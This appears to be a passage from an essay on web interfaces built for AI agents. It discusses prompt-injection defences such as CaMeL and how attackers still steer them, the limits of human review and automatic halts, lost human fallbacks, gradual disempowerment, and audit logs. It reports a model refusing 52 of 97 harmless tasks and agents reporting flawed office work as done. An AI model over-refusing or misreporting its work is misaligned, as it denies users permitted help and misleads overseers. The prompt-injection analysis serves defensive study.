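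A company might accept that drawback for an agent that handles payments, but not for one that looks up restaurants. Relying on a model's own caution also has a drawback. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks on the attack benchmark, possibly because the setting resembled a security test.

Agent-facing interfaces make this defence easier to use. Because the planning model writes its program in advance, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what each tool returns, which a well-designed interface would already include. Screens are much harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type. An average plan needed about 41 function calls and 40 branches to allow for things like unexpected pop-ups, compared with 5 and 4 in an earlier test with ordinary functions. The adapted agents kept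 at most 57 percent of the leading models' performance, and attackers could still trick the reading model into choosing the wrong branch.

Prompt injection affects any agent that reads untrusted text, so redesigning the infrastructure doesn't cause it. Redesign could considerably reduce the harm. But CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection, treats tool descriptions as trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a site that misdescribes its own functions.

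### Reviewing an agent that is fifty times faster

Suppose a person takes one action every ten seconds, and a reviewer needs ten seconds to check each action. An agent that works fifty times faster than the person takes five actions a second, or 18,000 an hour. One reviewer can check 360 of them in that hour, or 2 percent, so checking them all would take 50 reviewers.

A random 2 percent sample of an agent's actions is good at finding repeated mistakes. If the agent makes the same mistake 100 times, the sample has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. But those 100 actions could take only 20 seconds, so the damage may be done before the reviewer sees the first one. A single serious mistake has a 2 percent chance of being in the sample.

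Functions reduce the number of actions to check. If a task takes 50 clicks, the agent completes 360 tasks an hour. If the same task takes 4 calls, the 360 tasks need only 1,440 actions, and the reviewer can check a quarter of them in an hour. But if a call takes no longer than a click, the agent finishes those tasks in less than five minutes. If its owner gives it more work for the rest of the hour, the reviewer can again check only 2 percent of its actions.

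Human review is easier if people check only consequential actions, such as spending money or deleting something. If agents take 18,000 actions an hour and one in a hundred is consequential, one reviewer spending ten seconds on each can check an hour's worth in half an hour. At a minute each, the work would take three reviewers. This works only if someone has marked the right actions as consequential, and a person who approves hundreds of requests may stop reading them properly.

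Redesigning infrastructure for agents makes their work harder to review because they act faster, but also easier because reviewers have fewer and clearer actions to check. The net effect depends on whether owners use the time saved for review or for more work.

### Automatic halts

Stock exchanges faced a similar problem when computers began trading faster than people could follow. One of their remedies is the circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when prices move too far. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987.

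Automatic trading halts have a mixed record. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent, just short of the 10 percent that would have triggered a market-wide halt. A separate safeguard in Chicago paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. Some individual shares kept falling, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators then introduced limits for individual shares and lowered the market-wide threshold to 7 percent. The new market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time.

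China's circuit breaker worked much worse. In its first week, in January 2016, it closed the stock markets early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, and regulators suspended the system the same week.

A service could halt agents in a similar way, for example when one deletes more than 50 records in a minute. Functions make this easier, because a service can count calls to "delete" more reliably than it can interpret clicks. But halting agents is harder than halting trading, because an exchange can watch a single price, stop all trading in one place and cancel bad trades afterwards. An agent working across ten websites might stay below the limit on each. A halt would also miss a single disastrous purchase, and it could do harm by leaving a task half finished.

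### Services without a page for people

Stopping an agent is useful only if a person can then take over. An ordinary web page lets a person do that, but owners may drop their pages if few people still use them.

Suppose a hotel chain spends $200,000 a year on its booking site. If people make 100,000 bookings there, the site costs $2 per booking. If agents take over and people make only 5,000, it costs $40 per booking, which gives the chain a reason to close it. Closing it could shut out people who can't afford an agent or don't trust one, and everyone else would lose a fallback for when their agent's provider has an outage or suspends their account. The TAG's October comment warns of this outcome, a "web for agents" on which people can no longer use some sites in the usual ways.

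People would also lose an independent way to check the agent's work. A traveller who can reach the hotel only through an agent has to ask the agent whether the booking is right. In the office tasks described earlier, agents usually reported flawed work as done. *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026) holds that software acting for someone on the web owes that person protection, honesty and loyalty, but even an honest agent can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

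Redesign could directly cause this kind of dependence. An owner has to keep ordinary pages working while agents click through them, but could close those pages once agents have a complete set of functions to use instead. Owners could avoid the problem by keeping a simple page or a staffed phone line. According to Accessibility.build, Le Hegaret's paper proposes a declaration that AI-only channels should not replace the human web, but the declaration would not bind anyone.

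### Gradual disempowerment and the case for logs

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that dependence could spread through society. Economies and governments respond to people partly because they need people's work, spending and cooperation. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and people have fewer ways to correct them. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losing it in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, even without hostile AI or a sudden advance.

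Their argument doesn't depend on websites, but it would fit well with an economy in which agents deal with each other through interfaces made for agents, because the process wouldn't need to make sense to a person. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. People who are losing jobs or rights might well interrupt that progress.

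Supporters of redesign can reply that agent-facing interfaces make agents easier to audit. Foerster and colleagues note that a function for sending an email has a clear meaning, while a click at a certain position could log in or delete data, depending on what is on the screen. An auditor with complete logs could search a million function calls for every refund above £500. With clicks, the auditor would first have to reconstruct what was on each screen. In the TAG's discussion, Idan Levin argued that a dedicated interface gives one clear place to control and monitor agents. His point is sound, though his company published a benchmark that favours WebMCP.

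For such an audit to work, the log has to include the call, the function's description at the time, and the data the function returned. From the call alone, an auditor can see that the agent bought a £180 ticket, but not that the function had left out the £25 bag charge. Someone also has to read the log soon enough to stop or reverse the action.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about power as well as knowledge, so good logs address only part of it. Suppose a government uses agents to decide benefit claims. A complete log might show a claimant exactly which rule and data led to a refusal, but that would not help much if the office no longer employed anyone with the authority to change the decision.
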